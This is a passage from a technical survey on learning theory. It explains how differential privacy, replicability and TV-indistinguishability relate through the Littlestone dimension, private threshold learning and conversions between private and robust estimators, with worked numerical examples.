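Even a polynomial in d can be enormous compared with n. Because n only has to exceed a constant multiple of log* d, d could be as large as a tower of exponentials, 2^(2^(2^…)), whose height is proportional to n. For n = 1,000, the conversion by subsampling needs a constant multiple of a million examples, while a bound polynomial in such a d is far too large to write out in digits. This comparison assumes that nothing is known about the class except that it has a private learner with n examples. If d is already known to be 3, for example, the sample size depends on that value and not on n.

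| | Bun and colleagues | Kalavasis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Problems covered | Any statistical task with finitely many outputs | Classification with two labels, when some classifier in the class is perfect |
| Infinite sets of inputs | Only if they are countable, through the reference measure | Allowed |
| Role of the private algorithm | The new program samples from its output distribution | Only proves that d is finite |
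| Accuracy | Same as the private algorithm's | Any desired level |
| Sample size in terms of n | About n² | Up to a tower of exponentials |

Kalavasis and colleagues expect their argument to extend to more than two labels, because other researchers have proved the necessary results about Littlestone dimension and stable learners. For regression, a private algorithm also implies that a suitable version of the dimension is finite, but in 2023 they did not know how to get a stable learner from this.

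### Strengthening weak privacy

Converting a private algorithm to a replicable one and back can improve its privacy. Subsampling lowers ε and δ in the same proportion, so making δ very small this way requires a very large dataset. If an algorithm uses 1,000 records and has δ = 10⁻¹², reducing δ to 10⁻³⁰ by subsampling would take 10²¹ records.

Bun and colleagues make the differentially private algorithm replicable, run it on many blocks of data, and choose an output by private vote. If the original algorithm has ε = 0.1 and a sufficiently small δ, the new one can have any positive ε and δ. For a fixed failure probability, the new algorithm needs a constant multiple of n²·log(1/δ)/ε records, where n is the number the original uses and ε and δ are the new parameters. Reducing δ from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻³⁰ multiplies log(1/δ) by only 2.5. Because of the factor of n², converting to a replicable algorithm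 and back is worthwhile only if the target δ is very small.

Bun, Livni and Moran had already shown that such an improvement exists for private classification. Their proof used the Littlestone dimension, so it gave no practical procedure and allowed sample sizes as large as a tower of exponentials. They asked for an explicit algorithm, and the round trip provides one for every task with finitely many outputs.

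### Learning without a perfect classifier

Many private learners work only in the realizable setting, where some classifier in the class fits the labels perfectly. Real labels contain errors, so it is useful to convert such a learner into an agnostic one, which doesn't require a perfect fit. Beimel, Nissim and Stemmer found a private conversion, but it depends on uniform convergence, meaning that every classifier in the class has nearly the same error rate on the sample as on the population. The sample size therefore grows with the VC dimension, even if the inputs come from a family of distributions on which learning is much easier.

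Bun and colleagues avoid this for finite domains by making the private learner replicable and then doing the following.

1. Take a set of inputs without labels, and write down every way the class could label them.
2. Run the replicable learner on each of these labelled sets, with the same seed.
3. Discard the resulting classifiers that do badly on fresh examples with real labels.
4. Repeat on new data, and replicably output a classifier that survives in a large share of the repetitions.

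One of the labellings in step 1 comes from the best classifier in the class. The learner's problem is realizable on that labelling, so it usually finds a classifier nearly as good as the best one. With a good seed, it also finds the same classifier on most sets of inputs, so that classifier appears repeatedly in step 4. A learner that is private but not replicable might return a different good classifier each time, and none would appear more often than the others. A private vote then turns the replicable agnostic learner into a private one.

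If the realizable learner needs n examples, the agnostic one needs at most about n⁶·log(1/β)/α², up to logarithmic factors, for any VC dimension. For n = 1,000, n⁶ is 10¹⁸. The exponent is 6 to allow for classes that can label the inputs in every possible way, and classes with a small VC dimension need far fewer examples. The procedure can also be slow, because it tries every labelling the class allows, and m inputs can have up to 2^m labellings.

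## What the equivalence means and which learning problems it covers

The conversions between privacy and replicability produce new algorithms, so they do not show that the two properties are the same. Researchers still call replicability, TV-indistinguishability and differential privacy "equivalent", and use the word for claims of quite different strength.

The strongest equivalence is between replicability and TV-indistinguishability. Kalavasis and colleagues call two learning rules equivalent if they have the same output distribution on every sample. If a reference measure exists, correlated sampling turns a TV-indistinguishable algorithm into an equivalent replicable one. The new algorithm keeps every property that depends only on output distributions, including accuracy and privacy. For example, the private count of a million coin tosses keeps its ε of 0.0001 when a team re-implements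 it with correlated sampling, so the new program is both private and replicable.

Conversions for general statistical tasks preserve less. *Differential privacy from axioms* (2025) calls an algorithm A' (β, β')-equivalent to A if A' solves, with failure probability β', every statistical task that A solves with failure probability β. A' may need more data than A and may give different answers, as long as they solve the same tasks. The private vote and the conversion by subsampling both produce algorithms that are equivalent in this sense.

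*The Bayesian Stability Zoo* (Moran, Schefler and Shafer, 2023) defines a still looser relation, called weak equivalence. Two stability properties are weakly equivalent if, for every class of classifiers, a PAC learner with one property exists exactly when a PAC learner with the other exists. The two learners need not be related. The argument through the Littlestone dimension establishes only weak equivalence.

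### One property without the other

A differentially private algorithm need not be replicable. Suppose two teams each ask 1,000 people a sensitive question, have them randomize their replies by tossing coins, and publish the full list of replies. This procedure is (ln 3, 0)-differentially private. If 30% of the population have the trait, the true answers of the two teams' respondents differ in about 420 of the 1,000 places. In those places, the first team's list matches the true answers of its own respondents about 315 times, while the second team's list matches those same answers only about 105 times. The TV distance between the two output distributions is therefore almost 1, so the lists will almost never match, however the teams share coins. The 30% can still be estimated replicably, by rounding the estimate to a random grid.

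Conversely, a replicable algorithm need not be private. Take the algorithm that rounds a coin's share of heads to a random grid, and modify it to output every toss if the first 100 are all heads and the next 100 are all tails. A coin that lands heads with probability p triggers this exception with probability p¹⁰⁰(1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which is at most 2⁻²⁰⁰, so the exception has almost no effect on ρ. But privacy has to hold for every dataset, however unlikely, and on a dataset that triggers the exception, changing one of those 200 tosses switches the output from the whole dataset to a single number. The algorithm therefore has no privacy guarantee with δ below 1.

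The exception is contrived, but the plain grid isn't private either. With 10,000 tosses and a grid of width 0.1, changing one toss makes outputs that together had probability 0.001 impossible, so δ must be at least 0.001 whatever ε is. That is ten times 1/n, too large for a meaningful privacy guarantee.

### Finite, countable and general domains

The kind of equivalence that holds depends on the domain, the set of possible inputs to a classifier. A finite domain has finitely many classifiers. A countable domain can have uncountably many classifiers, but it has only countably many samples of each size, which is enough to construct a reference measure.

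The table gives the strongest known form of each implication for classification. "Same outputs" means the output distributions stay the same, "conversion" means an explicit procedure, and "existence" means only that some learner with the other property exists.

| Implication | Finite domain | Countable domain | Any domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replicable → TV-indistinguishable | Same outputs | Same outputs | Same outputs |
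| TV-indistinguishable → replicable | Same outputs | Same outputs | Existence |
| Replicable → private | Conversion | Conversion | Conversion |
| Private → replicable | Conversion | Conversion | Existence |
| TV-indistinguishable → private | Conversion | Conversion | Existence |
| Private → TV-indistinguishable | Conversion | Conversion | Existence |

Kalavasis and colleagues state that, on any domain, a class has a replicable learner exactly when it has an approximately private one. Moran and colleagues credit them with this equivalence for PAC learning on any domain, but elsewhere in the same paper, their summary of known equivalences includes replicability only for countable domains. The two statements are compatible because Moran and colleagues don't claim that the equivalence fails on other domains.

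For classification, the equivalence holds without any condition on the domain, because neither the private vote nor the argument through the Littlestone dimension needs a reference measure. *Borsuk-Ulam and Replicable Learning of Large-Margin Halfspaces* also gives the equivalence in this form. Countability matters when the goal is to preserve a particular algorithm's output distributions, or when the task is not classification.

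### Mistake trees and the Littlestone dimension

The Littlestone dimension comes from online learning, in which a learner sees inputs one at a time, predicts each label and then sees the correct one. An adversary chooses the inputs and the labels, but some classifier in the class must fit all of them.

Consider classifiers of the form "1 for everyone older than t" and three people aged 20, 40 and 60. The adversary asks about the 40-year-old and gives whichever label the learner didn't predict. If that label is 0, the adversary asks about the 60-year-old next, and if it is 1, about the 20-year-old. The adversary contradicts the second prediction too. Some threshold fits each of the four possible outcomes:

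| Label of the 40-year-old | Next person | That person's label | A threshold that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60-year-old | 0 | 70 |
| 0 | 60-year-old | 1 | 50 |
| 1 | 20-year-old | 0 | 30 |
| 1 | 20-year-old | 1 | 10 |

So the adversary can force two mistakes on any learner. These questions and answers form a mistake tree of depth 2. A class shatters a mistake tree if, for each path from top to bottom, some classifier in the class gives all the labels on that path. The Littlestone dimension is the depth of the deepest complete tree that the class shatters, or infinity if the class shatters such trees of every depth.

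A tree of depth 3 would have eight paths, each requiring a different labelling, but thresholds can label three people in only four ways, so the dimension here is exactly 2. With N inputs, thresholds give N + 1 labellings, and a binary search tree is as deep as that number allows, so the dimension is log₂(N + 1), rounded down. For a million inputs this is 19.

The VC dimension of thresholds is 1 however many inputs there are. The VC dimension is the size of the largest fixed set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way, whereas in a mistake tree the next input can depend on the earlier labels. The Littlestone dimension is therefore never smaller than the VC dimension and can be far larger.

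In classification, a hypothesis class has an approximately private learner exactly when its Littlestone dimension is finite. Alon, Livni and colleagues (2018) proved in *Private PAC learning implies finite Littlestone dimension* that a finite dimension is necessary, and Bun, Livni and Moran proved that it is sufficient. The same condition determines whether the class has a replicable or a globally stable learner. Hopkins and Moran show that if the dimension is infinite, none of these learners does better than random guessing, so tolerating more errors does not help.

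Kalavasis and colleagues prove that a class with a TV-indistinguishable learner must have finite Littlestone dimension. Their proof covers only countable domains, but a short argument extends the result to all domains. Suppose a class has infinite Littlestone dimension, and pick one shattered tree of each depth. Each tree contains finitely many inputs, so together the trees contain countably many. A TV-indistinguishable learner for the whole domain would also work for populations restricted to these inputs. The theorem for countable domains would then give a private learner for a class of infinite dimension, which is impossible.

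Moran and colleagues list another equivalent condition, finite clique dimension. A clique of order m consists of 2^m samples with m labelled examples each. Each sample is consistent with some classifier in the class, and any two samples give opposite labels to some shared input. The paths through a shattered tree of depth m form such a clique, because any two paths give opposite labels to the input where they split.

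### Thresholds on the real line

Without a stability requirement, thresholds on the real line are among the easiest classes to learn. For a threshold on age, a learner can assign 1 to everyone at least as old as the youngest person labeled 1 in the sample. With n examples, its error exceeds α with probability at most (1 − α)^n, so 59 examples are enough for an error of at most 5% with probability at least 95%, for any population.

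But the Littlestone dimension is infinite when thresholds can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. An adversary can ask about 0.5, contradict the learner's prediction, and repeat this at the midpoint of the half that still contains possible thresholds. After k mistakes, the remaining interval has length 2^(−k) and still contains infinitely many thresholds, so the adversary never has to stop. A PAC learner gets random examples instead, and only has to label typical inputs correctly.

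Two teams can round their estimates of a coin's bias to the same random grid because accuracy there means being close to the true number. Rounding fails for thresholds because a threshold's error is the share of the population it mislabels. The whole population may lie within an interval much narrower than the grid's spacing, so nobody knows in advance how fine the grid has to be.

Alon and colleagues proved that no private learner can learn this class, even if it may output classifiers outside the class. Their four-step proof considers thresholds on N ordered inputs and a private learner that uses n examples.

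1. By Ramsey's theorem, there is a large set of k inputs on which the learner's behaviour depends almost entirely on order. For samples from this set in which half the labels are 0 and half are 1, the probability that the learner's classifier assigns 1 to an input x depends on how many sample points lie at or below x, but hardly at all on their exact values.
2. An accurate learner must give some low input a probability of at most 1/3 and some higher input a probability of at least 2/3. There are at most n sample points between them, so at one of these points the probability jumps by at least a constant multiple of 1/n.
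3. Leave a wide gap around that sample point and slide the point through the gap. All the resulting datasets differ from one another in one record, and the jump moves with the point.
4. Given about n² log n independent outputs for one of these datasets, an observer could estimate the probabilities well enough to find the jump by binary search, and so discover the record.

Privacy limits how well this search works. The privacy guarantee weakens with each extra output, but even with about n² log n outputs, an observer can tell apart at most exponentially many positions in about n². The gap can therefore contain only that many inputs, which also limits k. Ramsey's theorem guarantees a k roughly as large as the result of taking the logarithm of N about n times. Together, these bounds on k require n to be at least a constant multiple of log* N, so no finite number of examples is enough on an infinite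 domain.

The original proof assumes that δ is at most of order 1/(n² log n). Dharangutte and Sanyal (2026), in *New Lower Bounds for Private PAC Learning*, prove the same bound for any δ up to a small constant multiple of 1/n. This range cannot be extended much further, because running the simple threshold learner on a random 59 of the n examples is (0, 59/n)-differentially private and works on every domain.

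The private vote would turn a replicable learner for thresholds into a private learner whose sample size doesn't depend on N, which is impossible. So no replicable learner exists for thresholds on the real line, or even on the whole numbers. Thresholds can, however, be learned under the relaxed definitions of replicability in *Approximate Replicability in Learning*.

### Other classes that contain thresholds

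Saharon Shelah's theorem from model theory extends the result to every class of infinite Littlestone dimension. A class contains k thresholds if it has inputs x₁, …, x_k and classifiers h₁, …, h_k such that h_i assigns 1 to x_j exactly when i ≤ j. In Alon and colleagues' restatement of the theorem, a class of Littlestone dimension d contains at least ⌊log₂ d⌋ thresholds, and a class that contains d thresholds has Littlestone dimension at least ⌊log₂ d⌋. A class of infinite dimension therefore contains k thresholds for every k, and a stable learner for the class would also learn those thresholds.

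This rules out linear classifiers with two or more input variables, which are among the most common classifiers in practice. They become learnable if no input lies close to the boundary between the two labels. If inputs are scaled to length 1 and lie at least γ from the boundary, the Littlestone dimension is at most 1/γ² for any number of variables. There are then private and replicable learners whose sample size doesn't depend on the number of variables.

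Linear classifiers with such a margin form a "partial" class because labels near the boundary are undefined. *Borsuk-Ulam and Replicable Learning of Large-Margin Halfspaces* shows that the equivalence with global stability fails for partial classes. With d variables, a list-replicable learner needs a list of at least d/2 + 1 classifiers. For γ = 0.1 and 10,000 variables, the Littlestone dimension is at most 100, but the list must have at least 5,001 classifiers. Two teams can agree reliably on this problem if they share a seed, but not otherwise.

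### How much data a private learner needs

A finite Littlestone dimension d guarantees that a private learner exists but does not determine how much data it needs. The first general upper bound on the number of samples was doubly exponential in d. Later work lowered it to about d⁶ and then d⁵, and *Nearly Linear Private Learning of Littlestone Classes* (Moran and Yan, 2026) reduced it to O(d log d).

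Some classes need far fewer examples. For thresholds on N inputs, d is about log₂ N, but the number of examples needed grows only about as fast as log* N. Several researchers conjectured that a polynomial in the VC dimension and log* d would be enough for every class. Stemmer and Tsfadia (2026) disproved this in *Refuting the Log-Star Conjecture for Private Learning*, showing that some classes need a number of examples proportional to d log d even though their VC dimension is only 2.

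So private learners need unusually few examples to learn thresholds, given their Littlestone dimension. Dharangutte and Sanyal show that the VC and Littlestone dimensions together do not determine the number of examples needed either. They construct pairs of classes with the same VC dimension v and the same Littlestone dimension d where, up to logarithmic factors, one class needs v · log*(d/v) examples and the other needs v + log* d. The first needs more because it combines v independent threshold problems, and a private learner needs enough examples for each of them.

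### Why pure privacy is stricter

All these results concern approximate privacy. Moran and colleagues place pure privacy (δ = 0) in a separate family, based on whether the reference distribution may depend on the population. TV-indistinguishability allows a different reference P_D for each population D, while a purely private algorithm A has a single reference P for all populations. The output distribution A(S₀) on any fixed dataset S₀ can serve as P. Any other dataset S can be reached from S₀ by changing at most n records, one at a time, so the probability of any event under A(S) is at most e^(εn) times its probability under P. This argument fails when δ > 0, because an output that is impossible on S₀ may be likely on S.

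If the algorithm is accurate, P must assign probability at least about e^(−εn) to the set of good classifiers for each population. This can require a very large n. Suppose the inputs are the points of a p × p grid, where p is prime and lines wrap around at the edges, and each classifier assigns 1 to the points on one line. The Littlestone dimension is only 2. Two points determine a line, so a learner that predicts 0 until it has seen two points with label 1 makes at most two mistakes.

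For the same reason, two teams that each see two different points on the line can recover the same line, however large p is. P_D can therefore put almost all its probability on the correct line, whereas a fixed P has to cover all p² + p lines. If each population spreads half its probability over the points on one line and half over the rest, a single classifier can be accurate for at most about p of the lines, because two lines share at most one point. For some line, the good classifiers then have a total probability of at most about 1/p under P, so a purely private learner needs at least about ln(p)/ε examples. With ε = 0.1, that is about 140 when p is near a million and 280 when p is near a trillion. Combining the grids for all primes gives a class of Littlestone dimension 2 that has no purely private learner. Under approximate privacy, the sample size does not have to grow with p, and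 Dharangutte and Sanyal credit Vitaly Feldman and David Xiao with a learner that achieves this.

If an algorithm's output distribution always had to be close in TV distance to the same reference distribution P, the algorithm would have to almost ignore its data. Stability notions with a fixed reference therefore use looser measures, such as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between two distributions' probabilities. The divergence from P may grow with the sample size n, but only more slowly than n.

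| | Reference may depend on D | One reference for all D |
|---|---|---|
| Stability notions | Approximate privacy, replicability, TV-indistinguishability, global stability, one-way perfect generalization, max-information, KL stability | Pure privacy, KL stability with a fixed reference, pure one-way perfect generalization |
| A learner exists when this is finite | Littlestone dimension | Fractional clique dimension |
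| Private learning of thresholds on N inputs | About log* N examples | About log N examples |
| Private learning of lines on a p × p grid | Independent of p | About log p examples |

Moran and colleagues prove that the notions in the right-hand column are weakly equivalent. They include one-way perfect generalization and max-information in the left-hand column only for finite domains.

The fractional clique dimension comes from a game. One player chooses a probability distribution over classifiers, and the other chooses a sample of m examples that some classifier in the class fits. The first player wins if a classifier drawn from the distribution labels the whole sample correctly. Labelling by coin tosses would win with probability 2^(−m). If the class has a purely private learner, the first player's best winning probability falls only polynomially in m; otherwise, the first player can't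 do better than coin tosses for any m.

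## Robust statistics: the link through differential privacy

Differential privacy is related to robustness as well as to replicability. Suppose a team measures 10,000 adults whose heights follow a normal distribution with mean 170 cm and standard deviation 10 cm. The sample mean and median will both be within a few millimetres of 170 cm. If someone changes one record from 170 cm to 10 million cm, the mean rises by about 1,000 cm, but the median hardly moves because one changed record shifts it by at most one place in the ranking. Changing 100 records, or 1% of the data, moves the median at most to about the 49th or 51st percentile, 0.25 cm away. An adversary has to change about half the records to move the median arbitrarily far.

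In *From Robustness to Privacy and Back*, Asi, Ullman and Zakynthinou (2023) call an estimator of a quantity μ (τ, β, α)-robust if, with probability at least 1 − β over an honest sample, its answer stays within α of μ on every dataset that differs from the sample in at most a fraction τ of the records. The adversary may therefore look at the whole sample before choosing what to change. The median of 10,000 heights is (0.01, 0.05, 0.5)-robust if, with probability about 95%, no change to 1% of the records can move it more than 0.5 cm from μ = 170 cm. The mean is not robust for any α if the adversary can change even one record. A single outlier can also move an ordinary least-squares regression arbitrarily far (*Privately Evaluating Untrusted Black-Box Functions*, 2025).

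### An old observation

Cynthia Dwork and Jing Lei pointed out in 2009 that privacy and robustness both limit the effect of changed records. They observed that private algorithms are somewhat robust, and that robust estimators are a good starting point for designing private ones.

Robustness and differential privacy still differ a great deal. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024) explains that robust estimators typically tolerate changes to a constant fraction of the data, not just one record. But they only have to work when the uncorrupted data are well behaved, and they only need to give close answers, not close output distributions. The sample median, for instance, is robust but not private. It is deterministic, so if changing one record moves it from 170.02 to 170.03, an observer can tell the two datasets apart with certainty.

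Dwork and Lei also gave a general method, propose-test-release, for making a robust estimator private. The analyst proposes a limit on how far changing one record could move the estimate, then tests privately whether the dataset is far from every dataset that breaks the limit. If it is, the analyst releases the estimate with noise about 1/ε times the limit. Asi and colleagues point out that this makes the error larger than necessary by a factor of about 1/ε, which is tenfold for ε = 0.1.

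### From privacy to robustness

Private algorithms are robust without any modification. Suppose that on some dataset a purely ε-private algorithm gives a bad answer with probability at most β. Changing one record multiplies this probability by at most e^ε, and changing another multiplies it by at most e^ε again. After k changes, the probability of a bad answer is at most

e^(kε)·β.

This is called group privacy because it also limits what an observer can learn about k people together. For n = 10,000, ε = 1 and β = 10⁻⁶, it gives the following bounds.

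| Records changed | Share of the data | Bound on the failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.000003 |
| 5 | 0.05% | 0.00015 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.022 |
| 13 | 0.13% | 0.44 |
| 14 | 0.14% | none |

An algorithm with a failure probability of one in a million therefore tolerates about 0.1% corruption. To tolerate 1% and still fail at most 5% of the time, an algorithm would need a β of about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁵, and to tolerate 10% it would need about 3 × 10⁻⁴³⁶. In general, an algorithm tolerates about ln(1/β)/ε changes. Georgiev and Hopkins (2022), in *Privacy Induces Robustness*, conclude that for constant ε, tolerating a constant fraction of corrupted records requires β to be exponentially small in n.

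Even simple private algorithms can have such tiny failure probabilities. For example, adding Laplace noise with scale 0.0001 to the share of heads in 10,000 coin tosses gives ε = 1. If an answer is bad when it is more than 0.01 away from the original sample's share of heads, the probability of a bad answer is e⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. If an adversary changes 50 tosses, group privacy bounds this probability by e⁻⁵⁰, and a direct calculation gives about half of that. Although the estimate is a mean, it is robust because each toss counts as 0 or 1, so no record can be extreme.

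Running an algorithm r times on the same data and taking the median answer is the usual way to lower β, but it leaves ln(1/β)/ε about the same because ln(1/β) and ε both grow roughly in proportion to r. The algorithm therefore has to be reliable in a single run.

Georgiev and Hopkins illustrate the difference with two polynomial-time algorithms for estimating the mean of a Gaussian distribution when only k of its coordinates are nonzero. Up to logarithmic factors, the first needs (k² + ln(1/β))/(α²ε) samples. The second is much faster but needs k²·ln(1/β)/(α²ε). Doubling the first algorithm's sample size is enough to reach β = e^(−k²), and it then tolerates a corrupted fraction of about α²/2. For the second, group privacy guarantees tolerance to a corrupted fraction of only about α²/k², whatever β is. With k = 10 and α = 0.1, these fractions are 0.5% and 0.01%.

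Approximate privacy gives a weaker guarantee. With δ above 0, the bound of Georgiev and Hopkins becomes

e^(kε)·(β + kδ).

Even an (ε, δ)-differentially private algorithm that never fails on uncorrupted data is guaranteed to tolerate only about ln(1/δ)/ε changes to that data. For ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the bound on its failure probability exceeds 1 at 12 or more changes.

A better proof could not remove this limit. Suppose an algorithm counts the records with an impossible value, such as a height of −1 cm, and returns "no answer" with a probability that depends on the count. The probability is 0 when the count is 0 and rises as fast as privacy with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶ allows, reaching one in a million for one such record and 70% for 14. The algorithm always answers when the data contain no impossible values, but an adversary can usually prevent an answer by changing 14 records, however large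 the dataset is. Tolerating changes to a constant fraction of the records would require δ to be exponentially small in n, whereas designers normally only make it smaller than some power of 1/n.

### From robustness to privacy

The conversion from robust to private algorithms scores every possible answer by how many records someone would have to change to make the robust estimator output it. The algorithm then picks an answer t at random with probability proportional to

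e^(−ε·score(t)/2).

This method is a case of the exponential mechanism. Asi and colleagues trace its score to 2013 work on genomic data. John Duchi and Hilal Asi later studied the method's accuracy under the name "inverse-sensitivity mechanism".

The algorithm is private because changing one record changes every score by at most 1. Each answer's weight therefore changes by at most a factor of e^(ε/2), and so does the sum of all the weights. An answer's probability is its weight divided by this sum, so it changes by at most a factor of e^ε. This argument doesn't use robustness, which is needed only for accuracy, so it works for any deterministic estimator and any dataset.

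The median, which *Differentially Private Nonparametric Confidence Intervals Under Minimal Distributional Assumptions* (2025) also uses as its example, shows how this works. Suppose 1,001 people give their ages in whole years, the median is 40, and there are 21 people of each age near the middle. Suppose also that the 501st person in order of age is the middle one of the 40-year-olds. Raising the median to 41 then requires changing 11 records from 40 or below to 41 or above. Raising it to 42 takes another 21 changes.

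| Answer | Records to change | Probability with ε = 0.2 | Probability with ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 56.9% | 99.2% |
| 39 or 41 | 11 | 18.9% each | 0.4% each |
| 38 or 42 | 32 | 2.3% each | about 0 |
| 37 or 43 | 53 | 0.3% each | about 0 |

With ε = 0.2, the algorithm's answer is within one year of the sample median about 95% of the time. The same method would be useless for the mean if ages had no upper limit, because changing a single record could produce any mean, so every answer except the true mean would have a score of 1. *Privately Estimating Black-Box Statistics* (2025) makes the general point that an answer with a low score is a good approximation if the function changes little near the dataset.

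### The dimension factor

Answers with high scores are individually unlikely, but there can be a great many of them. Asi and colleagues account for this by comparing volumes. Suppose the answer is a list of d numbers, and every answer lies within distance R of the origin. For continuous answers they smooth the score, giving t the lowest score of any answer within a small distance α₀. All answers within α₀ of the robust estimate then have score 0. The whole range of possible answers has at most (R/α₀ + 1)^d times the volume of that small ball, so the probability of picking an answer with score K or more is at most

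e^(−Kε/2)·(R/α₀ + 1)^d.

This is at most β if

K = 2·(d·ln(R/α₀ + 1) + ln(1/β))/ε.

If the robust estimator tolerates K changed records with error α, and α₀ is at most α, the private algorithm has error at most 4α with probability at least 1 − 2β. The table gives K for n = 10,000, ε = 1, β = 10⁻⁶, R = 100 and α₀ = 0.1.

| Dimension d | Changes the estimator must tolerate | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|
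| 1 | 42 | 0.4% |
| 10 | 166 | 1.7% |
| 100 | 1,410 | 14% |
| 1,000 | 13,846 | more than all of it |

In one dimension, the two conversions nearly match. Asi and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the best ε-private estimator has the same error, up to a constant factor, as the best estimator that tolerates a corrupted fraction of order log(n)/(nε). The failure probabilities differ slightly. For 10,000 records and ε = 1, privacy is about as demanding as tolerating a few dozen corrupted records. In d dimensions, their general result has a gap of roughly a factor of d.

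For some problems this gap closes, because good private algorithms are so reliable. Hopkins, Kamath and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Implies Privacy in Statistical Estimation*, found the same conversion independently and analysed it using the estimator's error at every level of corruption. For the mean of a d-dimensional Gaussian with known covariance, they get a private estimator with error of order α from

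n ≫ d/α² + (d + ln(1/β))/(αε) + d·ln(R)/ε

samples. With d = 100, α = 0.1, ε = 1, β = 10⁻⁶ and R = 1,000, and leaving out constants, the terms are 10,000, about 1,140 and about 690. The first term is the price of estimating the mean without privacy, so privacy adds little. Lowering β to e^(−d) only doubles the middle term. Group privacy then makes the estimator robust to about d/ε changes, which is also about what the conversion needs in the first place, apart from the term with R.

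The volume argument can greatly overestimate how much space an estimator's answers fill under corruption. Hopkins and colleagues show that it does so for a suitable estimator when the error is the largest error in any coordinate. A more careful analysis then replaces a term d/(αε) with d^(2/3)/(αε^(2/3)) + √d/(αε), but the proof has to use details of the estimator beyond its robustness.

Pure privacy also needs the limit R, because no probability distribution can spread evenly over an unbounded range. Approximate privacy removes this limit by giving zero probability to answers with scores above a cutoff, but privacy can then fail on strange datasets, where the robustness guarantee doesn't apply. Asi and colleagues therefore first run a private test in the style of propose-test-release. Hopkins and colleagues instead require an estimator that is robust in the worst case. It may reject a dataset,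 but whenever it accepts two datasets that differ in a given fraction of their records, its answers on them must be within a limited distance of each other.

### When the conversion runs in polynomial time

Computing a score can mean searching through every possible way to change the data, so the general conversion preserves accuracy but not speed. Hopkins and colleagues make it fast in some cases with the sum-of-squares method, which replaces a hard search by a convex optimization problem. *Sample-Optimal Private Regression in Polynomial Time* and a later paper on discrete distributions restate what their theorem needs:

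- Changing one record changes every score by at most 1.
- On the line between two answers, no score exceeds the higher of the two scores at the ends.
- A computer can find the score of any answer, to any desired precision, in polynomial time.
- It can also find, in polynomial time, a small ball of answers whose scores are within 1 of the lowest.

The second condition makes each set of low-scoring answers convex, so a program can sample from it efficiently.

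These conditions cover the mean and covariance of high-dimensional Gaussians. Ignoring accuracy and privacy parameters, Hopkins and colleagues learn an arbitrary d-dimensional Gaussian with about d² samples. Earlier polynomial-time algorithms that were both robust and private needed about d^3.5. For d = 100, this is a reduction from 10 million to 10,000. *Sample-Optimal Private Regression in Polynomial Time* (2025) uses the same theorem for regression, and *Efficient and Optimal Learning of Discrete Distributions with Person-Level Privacy* (2026) uses it when each person may contribute many records.

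*Computation-Utility-Privacy Tradeoffs in Bayesian Estimation* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to Bayesian estimation of a Gaussian mean. With a Gaussian prior, the best estimate is the sample mean moved somewhat towards the prior mean, so a private algorithm that competes with this estimate has to estimate the sample mean itself. The sample mean is the standard example of a statistic that isn't robust. But uncorrupted Gaussian data contain almost no extreme values, and an estimator can use this to recover approximately what the sample mean was before any data were corrupted.

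Chen and colleagues' polynomial-time algorithm is less accurate than their exponential-time one. For a prior about as wide as the sampling error, the polynomial-time algorithm's error relative to the Bayesian estimate is of order d^(3/4)/(ε^(1/2)·n^(3/4)), and the exponential-time algorithm's is of order d/(εn), leaving out logarithms and the dependence on β. With d = 100, n = 10,000 and ε = 1, these errors are about 0.03 and 0.01, while the sampling error of the mean is about 0.1. Chen and colleagues give evidence that no polynomial-time algorithm can close this gap when β is exponentially small in d. The evidence relies on a heuristic about algorithms based on low-degree polynomials, so it is weaker than a proof.

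### Joining the chain to replicability

Two separate sets of theorems link replicability, privacy and robustness, one connecting replicability with privacy and the other connecting privacy with robustness. No single theorem appears to establish an equivalence between all three. The theorems on replicability and privacy cover statistical tasks in general, with conditions on the outputs, while those on privacy and robustness are mostly about estimating numbers.

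One recent result draws on replicability, differential privacy and robustness together. *Computationally Efficient Replicable Learning of Parities and Applications* (Noivirt, Sorrell and Tsfadia, 2026) gives a polynomial-time replicable learner for parities, which are classifiers that report whether a hidden subset of the input bits contains an odd number of 1s. Lowering the learner's failure probability β adds only a term of order log(1/β)/α to the sample size, where α is the permitted error. Georgiev and Hopkins had shown that a polynomial-time, purely private learner can't match this dependence on β, because it would be robust enough to learn parities from corrupted labels, which is NP-hard. So no general polynomial-time conversion from replicability to pure privacy can preserve how the sample size depends on β, even for classes that have efficient purely private learners. This argument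 assumes RP ≠ NP, meaning that efficient randomized algorithms can't solve NP-hard problems.

Replicability alone does not protect against an adversary who knows the seed. Suppose every record is a 64-bit number, and the seed selects a random function that computes a 64-bit code from all the records except the first. We can modify any replicable algorithm to output nonsense when the first record equals this code. On uncorrupted data this happens with probability 2⁻⁶⁴ for every population, so the change hardly affects replicability or accuracy. But an adversary who sees the data and the seed can trigger the nonsense output by setting the first record to the code.

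The private vote, which splits the data into blocks and publishes the most common output, gives some protection against changed records. In the earlier example with 60 blocks, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, it fails about once in 16,000 runs if 48 blocks agree on the reference output. To get robustness through the chain, we apply group privacy to this failure rate. This bounds the probability of failure at about 3% for 6 changed records and 58% for 9, but gives no guarantee for 10. Even if the vote never failed on honest data, the δ in its privacy guarantee would leave the chain with no guarantee from 12 changes onwards.

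Counting the votes directly gives a better bound, though this is a derivation from how the vote works, not a published theorem. At worst, changing c records moves c votes from the reference output to a rival. With c = 10, the reference output still has at least 38 votes and any rival has at most 22. The threshold is 30 and the noise has scale 2, so the vote fails with probability about 1%. This holds even if the adversary knows the blocks' shared seed, as long as the noise stays secret.

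If each block has m records, the vote in this example tolerates 10 changes among 60m records, a fraction of 1/(6m). Adding blocks barely raises this fraction, which stays of order 1/m. If 80% of B blocks vote for the reference output, an adversary can create a tie by changing one record in each of 0.3B blocks, or 0.3/m of all records. With 60 blocks of 1,000 records, the vote tolerates about 10 bad records in 60,000, while the sample median would easily tolerate 600. The general guarantee cannot be much better, because an adversary can ruin half the votes of the algorithm with the 64-bit code by changing one record in each of half the blocks.

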